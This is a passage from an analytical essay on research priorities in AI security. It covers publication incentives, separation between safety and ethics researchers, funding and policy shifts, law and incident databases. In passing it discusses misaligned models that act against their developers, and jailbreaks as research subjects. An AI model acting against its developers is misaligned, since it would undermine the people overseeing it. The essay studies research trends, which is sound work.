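Zhang compared attacks with defences, not privacy with bias, and warned that the reviews may not fully capture safety, alignment, governance and trustworthiness. The argument is easier to apply here if papers are sorted into those that show a system failing and those that try to fix it. Every subject has both kinds. Privacy has membership inference and differential privacy. Bias has tests that change the name on a job application and methods for reducing any difference the name makes. Alignment has red-teaming and alignment training.

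| Proposed incentive | Effect on bias and alignment research | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Each new model is a new target | Applies equally, since anyone can repeat a bias test on a new model | Acceptance rates for old attacks and old bias tests repeated on new models |
| One failure is enough | Helps papers that find bias or misalignment, and hurts papers that try to fix them | Acceptance rates for papers on failures and on fixes within each subject |
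| Later work can overturn a fix | Hurts alignment training, which a new jailbreak can defeat | Reviewers' reasons for rejecting papers on alignment training |
| Fixes cost more | Hurts fixes, and also audits of systems in use | The time and money behind papers of each kind |
| Companies keep fixes private | Hides alignment work, and perhaps work on bias | Comparisons of internal and published work |

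These incentives would therefore lead researchers to publish more on failures than on fixes in every subject, but they don't predict more papers on privacy than on bias. Göllner and colleagues' large privacy group consisted mostly of ways to protect data, and Zhang's own sample includes a review of differential privacy that cites 31 defences and no attacks. A preference for attacks can't account for the prominence of this defensive work. Some attack papers filed under privacy also have other aims. Meeus and colleagues found that earlier work on membership inference was mostly about privacy and security, while recent work was increasingly about detecting copyrighted books or leaked test questions in training data.

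The incentive explanation fits alignment training better, because alignment training resembles a defence. A developer who claims to have trained a model to refuse harmful requests has to show that it refuses them however they are worded, and anyone with a new jailbreak can disprove the claim. Even so, alignment training was the second or third largest safety subject in the conference counts, so any disadvantage hasn't stopped it from growing.

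A more likely barrier to bias papers at security conferences is the need for an attacker. The S&P reviewer considers a vague description of the attacker a serious fault, so researchers who study bias that nobody introduced deliberately will probably submit their papers elsewhere without ever being rejected by a security conference.

ICML's *DIG-BUGS* workshop, where Evtimov spoke, named bias as one of its three main themes, along with privacy and attacks such as data poisoning. Only four of the 32 posters in its programme have "bias" in the title. In one, the word refers to a statistical correction in a training algorithm. Another concerns lookahead bias, where a model already knows the events it is supposed to predict, and a third concerns bias that an attacker plants. Since the organisers had asked for work on bias, the shortage at this one workshop probably had more to do with what researchers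 chose to submit than with any lack of interest from the organisers.

Comparing submissions with acceptances would answer much of this question. ICLR makes rejected papers and their reviews public, so a researcher could label submissions by subject and by whether they report a failure or a fix, then compare acceptance rates among papers with similar scores for technical quality. Security conferences generally keep rejected papers confidential, so only their programme chairs could make the same comparison.

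## Do the researchers who study bias, alignment and security work apart?

Researchers who study bias and researchers who study alignment mostly work apart. They tend to publish in different places, seldom write papers together and rarely discuss each other's arguments. This supports the explanation that work on bias and alignment exists but lies outside the literature that reviewers of AI security search. The separation may not be unusual, since specialists in most fields keep to their own subject. There is much less evidence on security researchers, because the largest study of who works with whom left out the main security conferences.

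### Where each subject appears

Security researchers publish much of their work on attacks at conferences such as USENIX Security and IEEE S&P. People who study bias have two conferences of their own, FAccT (Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency) and AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society), which both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) collected every paper from both up to July 2025, 942 from FAccT and 833 from AIES.

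Alignment researchers have no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, according to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who therefore had to assemble their own set of 1,780 safety papers. They started from their earlier review of AI safety and added papers from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, including preprints, which databases often leave out. Juric and colleagues noticed in 2020 that Web of Science in particular had few AI safety papers. Even Roytburg and Miller, who excluded preprints from their count of conference papers, cite a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum to explain what alignment research covers.

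A literature review can therefore miss work on bias and work on alignment for different reasons. FAccT is a conference of the ACM, the main professional society for computer scientists, and reviewers can find its papers in the ACM's library with the right keywords. If a review that searched this library contains little on bias, the search terms are a likelier cause than gaps in the library. But no keywords will find an alignment post that the database doesn't contain.

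These separate venues also account for only part of the work. The table groups Roytburg and Miller's counts by type of conference. SaTML, the conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, is the only one of the twelve conferences with security in its name.

| Conferences, 2020–2025 | All papers | Safety or ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT and AIES | 1,473 | 1,349 | 92% |
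| SaTML | 130 | 112 | 86% |
| Four on general machine learning | 48,122 | 2,825 | 6% |
| Language processing | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4% |

More than three quarters of the 6,442 safety and ethics papers came from the general and language-processing conferences, which publish both kinds. Even if all 1,349 papers from FAccT and AIES were among the 2,959 with only ethics keywords, the other 1,610 (54%) would have appeared elsewhere. A reader who never opens the FAccT proceedings can therefore still find plenty of ethics research, though it is a small part of the very large programme at a conference like NeurIPS.

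### Who studies bias

Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, looked at the people behind bias research. They searched five databases and the FAccT proceedings, followed citations from the papers they found, and ended up with 692 papers, nearly all from 2015 or later. They gave each paper one main subject:

- general methods for defining, measuring or reducing bias: 319 papers (46%)
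- language models and language processing: 151 (22%)
- health: 115 (17%)
- recommender systems, which suggest things like films or products: 69 (10%)
- data in the form of networks, such as links between users: 38 (5%)

Output rose from 53 papers in 2021 to 145 in 2023 and 156 in 2025, and most of the growth came from work on general methods and language models. The field grew along with chatbots, much as jailbreak research did.

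The people in this field are not outsiders to technical AI research. Google contributed the most to the papers on general methods when Shrestha and colleagues counted all authors, and Carnegie Mellon University contributed the most when they counted only first authors. Authors in the United States led 49% of all the papers and 58% of those on general methods. Chinese authors led 17% of the papers on language models but only 1.3% of those on general methods.

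Shrestha and colleagues worry about this concentration because researchers in other areas borrow their definitions and tests of fairness from the general work. They give the example of eye contact, which many people in Western countries see as a sign of confidence but which can seem disrespectful in Japan. Software that scored recorded job interviews might treat men and women equally but still mark down Japanese applicants for avoiding eye contact. They concede, however, that their data don't directly show that methods from a few countries work badly elsewhere. Their databases also favour research in English, so they probably understate how much other countries contribute.

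The corpus is a fairly small sample of bias research. It has less than half the number of papers that Silva and Oduro classed as fairness research at ten conferences, although it covers a longer period. The example search string from Shrestha and colleagues requires the term "decision-making", so it is more likely to find research on hiring or lending than research on stereotypes in text. The breakdown by subject is therefore only a rough guide.

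### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured separation through co-authorship. They took the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the 6,442 papers they studied, and linked any two who had written one together. Homophily, here the proportion of links that join two people from the same community, was 83.1% for the whole network, 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers.

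An overall figure higher than both of its parts looks like a mistake, but it isn't one. A link between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher counts once in the network as a whole, but it counts against both communities when each is measured separately. If S is the number of links within safety, E the number within ethics and C the number that cross between them, then:

safety homophily = S ÷ (S + C)

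ethics homophily = E ÷ (E + C)

overall homophily = (S + E) ÷ (S + E + C)

Suppose there are 100 links between safety and ethics. Given the two group percentages, there are then about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. The overall share of links that stay within a group is (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100), or 491 out of 591, which is 83.1%.

To find out whether 83.1% is high, Roytburg and Miller compared it with a shuffled baseline. They kept every link in place, randomly reassigned the safety and ethics labels 1,000 times, and recalculated the homophily each time. If two groups are about the same size, roughly half the links will join people with the same label by chance. Fewer than 1% of the shuffled versions matched the real network, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

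The shuffled baseline is easy to beat, though, because Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the keywords in their papers and used the same papers to link them. Two people who wrote all their papers together must get the same label. Any two specialisms would therefore score well above the baseline, even if they had no quarrel. A comparison with another pair of subjects at the same conferences, such as computer vision and robotics, would be more informative, but the study doesn't include one.

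The safety and ethics labels also overlap, since 2,328 of the 4,564 authors (51%) had keywords from both lists. Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but that can't be right. An exclusive safety author and an exclusive ethics author could never share a paper, because it would have to match only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. Every collaboration between the two groups must therefore include someone with keywords from both lists. The overall figure also follows exactly from the two group figures, which suggests that Roytburg and Miller assigned these mixed authors to one group or the other. If so, many of the "separate" researchers have published work with keywords from both lists.

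The 51% is also uncertain. The list of safety keywords includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that uses either word in its ordinary sense can get its authors counted as mixed.

### How fragile the links are

Roytburg and Miller also report that a few people connect the two communities. They found the shortest chains of co-authors between pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of these chains. (The abstract says that 5% of *papers* carry over 85% of the links, but the results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have many co-authors, and it would appear between almost any two groups.

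The same goes for their fragility test. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains running through the top 1% fell from 58% to zero, but the share also fell to zero with shuffled labels.

Their figures on distance are better evidence of a gap, though a modest one. Within five steps, 16.9% of the safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with the 21.5% that shuffled labels would predict. The appendix to the 2025 version also gives the figures within each community:

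| Pairs of authors | Can reach each other in 3 steps | In 5 steps | In 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safety researchers | 4.1% | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics researchers | 2.3% | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 1.8% | 16.9% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to reach a given safety researcher than to reach another ethics researcher. This may be because ethics researchers work in smaller, more scattered teams. The network is better described as a loose ethics community beside a tighter safety community than as two closed camps.

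The safety community has divisions of its own. In *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students mapped the co-authors of 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. They found that the leading AI companies publish a lot but seldom write with outsiders, and that universities are at the centre of the co-author network. A small group of people with several affiliations, many of whom moved between universities and industry, connects the rest. The students chose the papers by hand and asked readers to check the selection, so the map is only approximate.

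### Do they discuss each other's work?

Researchers can read each other's work without writing papers together, and citations would show this better than co-authorship does. The PhD students considered using citations but gave up, partly because they couldn't find a convincing way to weigh them in "a fast-moving field of posts and preprints." Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh instead had a language model read the papers, in full where possible, and rate how far each one engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both.

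By their measure, 95.4% of the papers did neither to any real extent. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field at all. That left 163 papers:

- 72 set the concerns of both fields side by side without discussing the tensions between them
- 59 engaged with the other field and tried to connect the two
- 32 rejected the other field's way of seeing the problem

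Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all the papers that the model had put into these three small groups, plus 100 of the rest. At first they agreed only moderately with the model, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed and changed their own scores when a reason convinced them, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly reflect the model's influence on their scores.

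Even if the 95.4% is accurate, it doesn't show hostility between the fields. Someone who writes about a robot exploring a warehouse safely has no particular reason to bring up racial discrimination. The figure does suggest that the fields usually don't engage with each other.

### The two arguments

Roytburg and Miller think that two arguments lie behind the separation. The first, which they call the distraction argument, comes from critics of AI safety. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias, criticised the field in *Wired* in 2022. These critics argue that money, talent and attention are limited, and that human extinction through AI is uncertain and perhaps unlikely, while discrimination by AI systems is happening now, mostly to people who were already badly off. In their view, each researcher who works on extinction is one fewer working on discrimination, so the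 people being harmed have to wait.

The main question is whether the two causes compete for the same resources. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this for public attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments that presented AI risks in different ways. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and their concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, accepts the result but objects to Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom", and concedes that one worry sometimes crowds out another.

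This answers only part of the argument, because a survey participant can worry about two things at once but a researcher can't spend the same year on both. In the University of Zurich's account of the study, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The conference counts are some further evidence against a trade-off, since the share of ethics papers didn't shrink as the number of safety papers grew rapidly. But ethics might have grown faster without the competition, and the counts don't show whether funders moved money from one to the other.

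The second argument, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, comes from engineering. A team that builds a model has to turn advice into something it can change, such as the training data or the objective. Ethics researchers often criticise whole social systems and call for "justice" or "inclusivity", and an engineer can't tell from these words what to change. On this view, the recommendations may be right and still be of little use.

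Some ethics research is open to this objection, but a lot of it isn't. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point to practical methods from the field, including tests for bias, datasheets that record how a dataset was collected and what it is for, and model cards, which do something similar for trained models. Fairness also has exact formulas, as the dispute over COMPAS showed, though people must choose between them.

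Roytburg and Miller think each field could use the other's tools, though they don't try to settle either argument. For instance, interpretability methods could help auditors find out why a system disadvantages a group, and ethics researchers could use their experience of involving the public in design to help decide which "human values" a model should follow. They also propose a benchmark that a model would pass only if it both resisted jailbreaks and treated groups fairly.

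These arguments probably do little to keep the fields apart day to day. Only 32 of the 3,536 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh could classify reject the other field's framing, and 26 of those are ethics papers. Some of the 26 make a third objection, that fears of losing control assume abilities that the systems in use often lack. The example Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite is from 2022, when the systems were much weaker. Researchers may argue more on social media and forums, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't study. In print, most seem to ignore the other field rather than argue against it, and different training and conferences would be enough to cause that.

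### Security researchers and bias

None of these figures measures the distance between security and bias research, which matters most for the claim about AI security. SaTML was the only security conference Roytburg and Miller included, and they instructed their language model not to count protecting a system from traditional cybersecurity threats as AI safety.

Experts have noticed a gap between these fields. In July 2022, two policy centres at Georgetown and Stanford brought together specialists in security, AI and law. The resulting report, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), urged people who study attacks on AI to consult those who study bias. Several participants thought weaknesses in AI systems were in some ways more like bias than like ordinary software flaws.

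Bias in a trained model resembles a security weakness. A programmer can usually fix an ordinary software flaw by changing the code. A weakness in a trained model comes from the way the training data and the learning algorithm interact, so developers find it hard to predict and may have to retrain the model to remove it, possibly making it perform worse. People also disagree about what counts as a weakness. Musser and colleagues ask, for example, whether someone who wears sunglasses in front of a facial recognition camera is attacking it. The same difficulties arise with a résumé screener that learned from old hiring records to favour one group. Musser and colleagues thought security researchers could learn from fairness researchers, who had long studied how poor data and design choices lead to harm.

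They also urged researchers who attack AI models to work more closely with ordinary cybersecurity staff, so the security side was itself divided.

The fields have shown some signs of contact since then. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found papers on jailbreaks and data poisoning at the ethics conferences, and work on differential privacy and federated learning in both of their collections. But the contact seems limited to shared topics. None of the 59 papers that tried to connect safety and ethics dealt with robustness or resistance to attacks, and neither did any of the 32 that rejected the other field. Of the papers that engaged with neither, 20% dealt with these subjects, and at that rate about 12 of the 59 would have. The two fields overlap mostly on questions of values, such as whose preferences a model should learn.

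Someone could measure the remaining gap by repeating the co-authorship study with USENIX Security and IEEE S&P alongside FAccT. Ideally, the study would label each author by something other than the papers that link them, such as their department or earlier work, so that the labels don't create part of the separation.

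## Do funders, governments and companies decide which subjects get studied?

Governments, companies and donors decide which subjects get money, but there is little evidence on whether their decisions change what researchers publish. The clearest decisions against research on bias date from 2025, too late to have affected most of the papers counted. Funders also treat bias and alignment differently. The British government removed bias from its AI institute's remit and, within six months, started a large fund for alignment.

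### Britain dropped bias and funded alignment

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and crime.

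It is less clear how much this changed. In the same announcement Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute was already doing little on bias, so the new name removed little. Others thought the loss was real, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies technology and society, who objected in The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

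Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that other parts of his department were dealing with bias through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. By this account, the government had moved the subject rather than abandoned it. Kyle gave no budgets, so the letter doesn't show whether bias research ended up with more money or less.

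Kyle also wrote that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. That left room for alignment research, and in July 2025 the institute launched a fund of over £15 million for it, according to *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to over £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is about £450,000 per project. A smaller institute programme, described in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and social systems, or at most £4 million in total.

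The fund's official call, also titled *The Alignment Project*, seeks ways to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned systems". One of its priority questions is how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security even when they are trying to. This wording suggests that alignment still gets funding because it can be framed as a security problem. Security research needs an attacker, and a model that works against its developers can be treated as one, whereas a résumé screener that favours one group of applicants can't, because it isn't trying to get past anyone's defences.

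Government funding for alignment research may not be steady. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round of *The Alignment Project* would open that summer, but by August the UK AI Security Institute said on the project's page that applications were closed and a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. The institute still expected to offer other academic grants.

### What NIST stopped asking for

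NIST, the US standards agency, founded a consortium of outside organisations in 2023 to support its work on safe and trustworthy AI. Its founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), listed 17 kinds of expertise that members could contribute. The list on NIST's membership page as of October 2026 has 11, and replaces "AI" with "super intelligence" throughout. These are the entries that matter for the claim about AI security:

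| Expertise NIST asked for | 2023 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fairness | Yes | No |
| AI safety | Yes | No |
| Responsible AI | Yes | No |
| Red-teaming | Yes | No |
| Explainability and interpretability | Yes | Yes |
| Security vulnerabilities | No | Yes |

Fairness disappeared and security vulnerabilities appeared, which fits the political explanation. But NIST also kept explainability, one of the subjects that researchers supposedly neglect, and dropped red-teaming, the main way to find jailbreaks. Red-teaming continued elsewhere in the agency. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and ExecutiveGov lists AI security and red-teaming, including tests for jailbreaks and prompt injection, among the centre's project areas.

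Most of the deletions probably date from early 2025, when NIST rewrote the agreement that consortium members sign. The new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from its list of members' skills and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias", WIRED reported in *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*. The earlier version had encouraged researchers to look for discrimination in model outputs, as Smith (2025) notes in *AI Bias Is Not Ideological. It's Science*. Stella Biderman, who runs Eleuther, a nonprofit member of the consortium, told WIRED that the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House".

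NIST removed these words from its own agreement. WIRED did not report that NIST told members to stop studying fairness, and was unsure whether the new wording would affect most researchers' work.

"Ideological bias" is also a different subject from the bias that fairness researchers study, though a keyword search for "bias" would find papers on both. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order barring federal agencies from buying chatbots with partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the order defines this as diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), critical race theory and "transgenderism". A company that sells to the government now has a reason to test its chatbot for political slant, but the order gives it little reason to test whether its hiring software treats Black and White applicants alike.

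When NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from its consortium's name in May 2026, it set up six task groups, including one called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. That group covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Two of these four subjects are security problems, and none is discrimination.

### Cuts to American grants

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, began cancelling grants in April 2025. According to NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025), the cancelled awards include those on DEI, environmental justice and misinformation. At least one dealt directly with bias in AI. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* describes a computer scientist who was studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *Political and Ideological Pressure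 in Software Engineering Research* (2026) lists two more cancelled grants, both for GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some genders than for others.

The cuts also affected security research. Eric Wustrow, an engineer at the University of Colorado Boulder, lost a grant for work against internet censorship in China and Iran. He asked whether officials had searched for certain words and ignored the context. The NSF says it has no list of words to avoid.

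The number of cancelled grants later passed 1,500, but few of them may have concerned bias in AI. More than half aimed to bring underrepresented groups into science, according to Chicago State University's *NSF's grant cuts fall heaviest on scientists from underrepresented groups*. Cancelling a programme that recruits Black students into computing seriously affects those students, but it doesn't directly remove a study of how a model treats Black people.

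The effect on new applications could be larger than the effect of the cancellations. The NSF still allows researchers to study people by race or sex if the characteristic is intrinsic to the question, the project isn't about widening participation in science, and it fills an important gap in knowledge. A test of hiring software could meet all three conditions. But the NSF also says that projects whose impact is limited to subgroups defined by protected characteristics don't fit its priorities. A cautious researcher might therefore apply for funding for something else, and a list of cancelled grants wouldn't show that.

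*Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* tries to measure the effect on publications. It reports that Google Scholar returned about 36,700 papers on DEI and software engineering for 2024 and about 33,000 for 2025, a fall of 10%. This is weak evidence because Google Scholar's totals are rough estimates, and its coverage of a recent year keeps growing as it indexes more papers. The search also covers authors worldwide, most of whom never had an NSF grant, and many of the 2025 papers describe research finished before the cuts.

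### When the words change but the research may not

Any fall in papers on bias after 2025 is also hard to interpret, because funders can change the vocabulary of research without cancelling it, and a count based on vocabulary then records a decline. This happened in American medical research. In March 2025 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) told its staff to have "DEI language" removed from awards that did not support DEI activities. Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, followed 37,790 continuing awards to see what happened to NIH's own statistics.

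NIH uses software to sort awards into spending categories based on their text, and one category is research on the health of racial and ethnic minorities. Among continuing projects in that category, 99.4% stayed in it if their summary was unchanged, but only 15.7% stayed if the new summary no longer named a racial or ethnic population. The projects kept their funding. Reviewers who couldn't see the software's decisions checked a random sample of 50 projects that had dropped out and judged that 42 had met the category's definition the year before.

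Some of the research may have changed too. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that no longer named the population, and found that 49 had changed their stated aims concerning that population. Xie and colleagues couldn't tell whether the scientists then did different work or only described it differently, or who had made the edits.

None of this concerns AI, but the same thing could easily happen to fairness research. An author who once wrote about "racial equity in hiring models" might now write about "consistent performance across subgroups" while running the same experiment. Keyword counts would miss the paper, and a language model that classifies papers by their abstracts might label it as reliability research instead of fairness research.

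### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers both bias and security. It classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and to take steps against them. Article 15 requires the systems to withstand errors and attacks, including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Under Article 13, companies that use the systems must be able to interpret their output.

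These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Because bias, robustness and explanation all belong to the same set of requirements, the delay reduces the immediate demand for research on each of them equally and can't explain why one would get more attention than another.

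The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, put even more emphasis on attacks. They require developers to carry out adversarial testing, the only kind of test that the Act names. The preamble lists loss of control and harmful bias among the risks developers should consider. A developer that wants to comply can therefore hire red-teamers at once, but has to work out for itself how to measure harmful bias.

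Privacy law has had more time to influence research. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. It covers almost any organisation that handles personal data about people in the EU, whether or not anyone has complained. This gives hospitals, banks and phone makers a lasting reason to want methods such as federated learning, the subject of the largest group of privacy studies in Göllner and colleagues' review. In the United States, federal law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing anything that identifies a respondent, which helps explain why it adopted differential privacy.

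Discrimination law is older still. The US Civil Rights Act banned employment discrimination in 1964. But an employer typically has to defend its methods only after somebody challenges them, as happened to Workday, so the pressure to buy a technical remedy comes later and less predictably. GDPR also makes it harder for a company to test whether its screening tool treats ethnic groups differently, because it generally forbids processing data on people's ethnic origin unless an exemption applies. The AI Act partly removes this obstacle by letting developers of high-risk systems use such data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

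Privacy law could plausibly have increased demand for privacy research, but the publication counts show little effect. GDPR was in force for all six years of the ten-conference count, and fairness papers still well outnumbered privacy papers. Researchers defined differential privacy in 2006, twelve years before GDPR took effect, so legal demand may have influenced the method's adoption more than its invention.

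### What companies and donors pay for

The large AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, in which they commit to extra safeguards once a model reaches certain dangerous capabilities. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks focus on the same risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, so a model could disadvantage Black job applicants across an entire industry without triggering the extra safeguards.

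Two companies are exceptions because they consider serious harm that a system could cause while working as intended, which the capability thresholds don't cover. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent AI ethics committee for mandatory review. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, includes discriminatory outcomes under harm from ordinary, non-malicious use.

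Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks determine which evaluations companies build, and that these evaluations then shape what researchers can get funded and published. The first claim is plausible, because a company with a threshold for cyber skills needs a test for them. Silva and Oduro don't test the second claim, and their data record only what papers are about. The subjects would be distributed the same way if the frameworks merely reflected what safety researchers already cared about.

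Even if Silva and Oduro are right, the frameworks would favour alignment along with some attack research, which is not the pattern claimed for AI security. The common triggers include neither privacy leaks nor discrimination, and the cyber trigger concerns a model's ability to attack other systems, not whether someone can fool an image classifier. The frameworks should encourage research on jailbreaks, since a safeguard against weapons instructions is useless if anyone can get around it with a prompt, and research on alignment, because they also cover loss of control.

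The funders behind Britain's Alignment Project have similar interests. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also support it. So do philanthropic and investment funds such as Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, along with public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. The government presents alignment as a way to build public trust and encourage people to adopt AI, which the companies also want. Fairness could be promoted the same way, since most employers want to avoid software that exposes them to lawsuits. Companies such as Google do contribute to research on bias.

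### Do the dates fit?

A decision can't cause papers written before it, so the table lists the main decisions alongside what publication counts had shown by the time of each one.

| Decision | Date | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR takes effect | May 2018 | In Zhang's sample, attack papers had outnumbered defence papers since about 2016 |
| First frontier safety frameworks | Late 2023 | Papers on language-model vulnerabilities were rising sharply |
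| Britain renames its institute, NIST rewrites its agreement and the NSF cancels grants | February to April 2025 | Göllner and colleagues had found privacy to be the largest subject in studies from about 2020 to 2022 |
| Alignment Project makes its first awards | February 2026 | Safety papers had grown about 38-fold since 2020 |

The decisions of 2025 came too late to create the pattern that reviewers describe, and too late to influence many of the conference papers dated 2025. AAAI, ICLR and ICML all closed submissions for their 2025 conferences before 14 February, when Britain renamed its institute. Together they published 10,215 of the 20,160 papers that Silva and Oduro counted for the year.

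The companies' frameworks are harder to rule out as a cause because they appeared shortly before the steepest rise in safety papers, between 2023 and 2024. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and the spread of chatbots would have increased the number of these papers regardless of company policies, so the two effects can't be separated by timing alone.

Research on a subject can also attract funding. The British institute announced its alignment fund after several years of rapid growth in safety research, when there were plenty of researchers to apply. A government that wants to fund a subject quickly will tend to choose one that already has researchers. The fund may therefore be partly a result of the growth, though it may well lead to more growth later.

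A rough calculation shows how much it might add. The papers on a subject come from two places:

papers = (funded projects × papers per project) + papers that the funding didn't pay for

If each of the 60 alignment projects leads to three conference papers, the fund will produce 180, equal to about 14% of all the safety papers at the ten conferences in 2025. Three per project is only a guess, and some of the researchers would have written about alignment anyway. But that many papers would show up in counts for 2027 or so, if anyone can identify which ones the fund paid for.

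### Linking money to papers

Xie and colleagues used award numbers in OpenAlex, a public index of academic publications, to link NIH projects to 1.25 million articles from 2016 to 2026. A similar study of AI would start with NSF awards and the British institute's grants, use the original proposals to sort them by subject, and link each one to the papers it funded. It would also need to record what researchers measured, because a paper that compares a model's results for Black and White applicants should count as fairness research whatever words are in its abstract.

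The cancelled grants offer a better test of whether funding shapes research than most funding decisions do. *An Analysis of Funding Patterns, Directorates, and Geographic Distribution*, a George Washington University project, describes Grant Witness, a public database of these grants that draws on freedom-of-information requests, NSF web pages and reports from researchers. In June 2025 a federal court in California ordered the NSF to reinstate some of the awards. The order covered researchers at the University of California, so it depended on where they worked and not on what they studied. Comparing the later papers of researchers who got their money back with those of researchers elsewhere who didn't would show how much losing a grant changes what people publish. There might be too few AI fairness projects in each group to say much about that subject alone.

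Company research would remain hard to study. Google's staff can publish papers without a grant number, and companies seldom publish what they spend on fairness, privacy or red-teaming. Authors' employers are on record, so a study could compare the subjects that company and university researchers choose. It could not show which projects a company declined to fund or which results it withheld.

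## Do the published papers match the harms that AI systems cause?

Published papers match the recorded harms only loosely, and the mismatch differs from the one that reviews of AI security suggest. The largest group of incidents in AI incident databases involves people using AI to defraud or deceive others. Discrimination usually appears more often than attacks on AI systems, and systems that act against their developers' wishes hardly appear at all. If research were proportional to recorded harm, there might be slightly more papers on bias, but there would be far fewer on alignment. However, the records come mainly from the news, which misses a lot of discrimination and probably many privacy leaks.

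### What the incident databases record

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects reports from journalists, researchers and the public. It includes alleged harms and near misses, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that takes its cases from a news feed. The monitor separates incidents, where AI led to harm, from hazards, where it could have.

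*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged these two sources with a third database and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026. A language model labelled each one. In 43% of incidents, people deliberately used AI to do harm, and in 13%, a system failed or misbehaved.

A breakdown of the AIID alone has more detail. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorts the database's incidents into seven domains, and Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, give the totals for 1,498 incidents as of June 2026:

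- malicious actors: 567 (38%)
- system safety, failures and limitations: 314 (21%)
- discrimination and toxicity: 243 (16%)
- misinformation: 196 (13%)
- privacy and security: 112 (7%)
- human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on a chatbot: 42 (3%)
- socioeconomic and environmental harms: 24 (2%)

"Malicious actors" are people who use AI against somebody else, for example by making a fake video of a politician. Attacks on the AI system itself, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, belong under privacy and security. Discrimination shares its domain with toxic content such as hate speech, so the 16% figure overstates discrimination alone.

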